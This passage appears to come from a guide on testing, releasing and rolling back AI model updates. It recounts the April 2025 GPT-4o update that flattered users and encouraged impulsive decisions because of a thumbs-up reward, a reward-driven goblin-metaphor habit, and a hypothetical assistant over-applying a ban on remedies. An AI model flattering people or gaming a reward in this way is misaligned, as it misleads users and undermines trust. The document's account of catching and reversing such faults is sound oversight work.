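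Some flips are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted only changes too large for random variation to explain easily. Between the same two Qwen generations, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, for an overall gain of 2.8 points. The new model improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, which the average does not show.

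Cacioli also compared this method with running each question only once, using an update from Llama 3 to 3.1. The single runs missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. These were small models, and most of their changes were in knowledge, not in following rules. A brief update with replay should cause far fewer flips than a new model generation, but the method of counting them is the same.

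The developer could run 1,000 unaffected prompts five times on each version of the assistant, then list and read those that passed at least three fewer times on the revised version. If 40 prompts got worse and 45 got better, the average would hardly move. But if 30 of the 40 mentioned plants or food, the assistant would be applying the ban on remedies too broadly.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests most at risk of a negative flip back to the old model. In three trials, choosing those requests with the better warning signal recovered between 29% and 40% of the lost answers. Overall accuracy clearly rose in only one trial, because the old model gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have got right. When the specification has been revised, this method could work only on topics the revision doesn't affect, since the old model still follows the old rules on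 the others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged such sycophancy, so the fault lay in the training and testing.

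OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives the details. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

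Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests, including most of those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

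A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The users' approval was real, and it came from the same preference for agreeable answers that the new reward had reinforced.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Fortune reported that free users got the old version back first and that paid users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

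OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

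### A brevity rule withdrawn after four days

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar failure in 2026, which involved a single instruction added to the system prompt to make Claude's programming tool less wordy. The instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm.

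Users were already complaining about the tool, so Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the brevity rule lowered performance by 3%, and the company withdrew the rule on 20 April.

The investigation was difficult because two other changes had made the tool worse, one since 4 March and the other since 26 March. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. One change was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It also tests every system prompt change on each model and releases risky changes gradually.

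### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands that share only if the results stay within limits set in advance. Each user's conversation happens only once, so the developer can't run a paired test and needs larger samples than a paired test would.

Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a day and 2% of them concern mental health. If 1% of users get the new version, it will have 200 such conversations a day and take 11 days to reach 2,200. At 10% of users, it will take little more than a day. Either way, users meet about 44 extra failures if the rate has risen from 5% to 7%, so a slower release doesn't reduce the harm done while detecting a small rise. It does reduce the harm from severe faults, which people notice after a few dozen conversations, and from faults that take days to develop.

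A reasonable schedule combines the two. The times below are rough assumptions for the assistant.

| Step | What it can catch | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on both versions | Known faults and case-by-case regressions | 1 day |
| Clinicians' checks and hands-on testing | Judge errors and faults that nobody has a test for | 4 days |
| Staff and volunteers | Problems in real conversations | 5 days |
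| 1% of users | Severe or slowly developing faults | 7 days |
| 10% of users | Small rises in failure rates | 3 days |

This schedule adds 20 days to an update that took three hours to train. The 10% stage would include about 6,000 mental health conversations, enough to allow for the judge errors assumed above. When the deployed model is causing harm, the developer should first change the prompt, as OpenAI did, and then release the trained correction on the full schedule.

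Each release needs a version record that identifies the base model, adapter, system prompt, specification, training data, reward and judge model, and includes the test results. This adds only minutes if software creates the record automatically. With these records, the developer can remove one change at a time when something goes wrong. The developer should still test the complete version, because the parts of the GPT-4o update had looked fine separately.

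Rollback means returning users to the previous version. Keeping that version ready to run does not delay the release and saves time in an emergency, especially if the developer has practised the switch. To roll back, the developer has to switch off the adapter and restore the old prompt and safeguards. This would also bring back the assistant's refusals and herbal advice, so the developer should prepare a fallback that adds the new rules to the old version's prompt and uses a safeguard model to block discussion of remedies.

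Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version. The developer can track refusals and complaints by topic, have the judge assess a random sample of answers, and send some of those answers to clinicians. Monitoring for a few weeks is sensible because Anthropic took 15 days to fix its deletion bug and 34 days to reverse its 4 March change, which had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort.

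Some faults are too small to notice in any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later used live traffic to trace the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward for that personality had favoured such metaphors, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality.

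OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it needed an extra instruction to suppress the habit. Reusing the models' own answers as training examples had probably strengthened the habit. The assistant's developer should therefore label every stored answer with the version that produced it, and keep answers from a withdrawn version out of later training data until someone has checked them.
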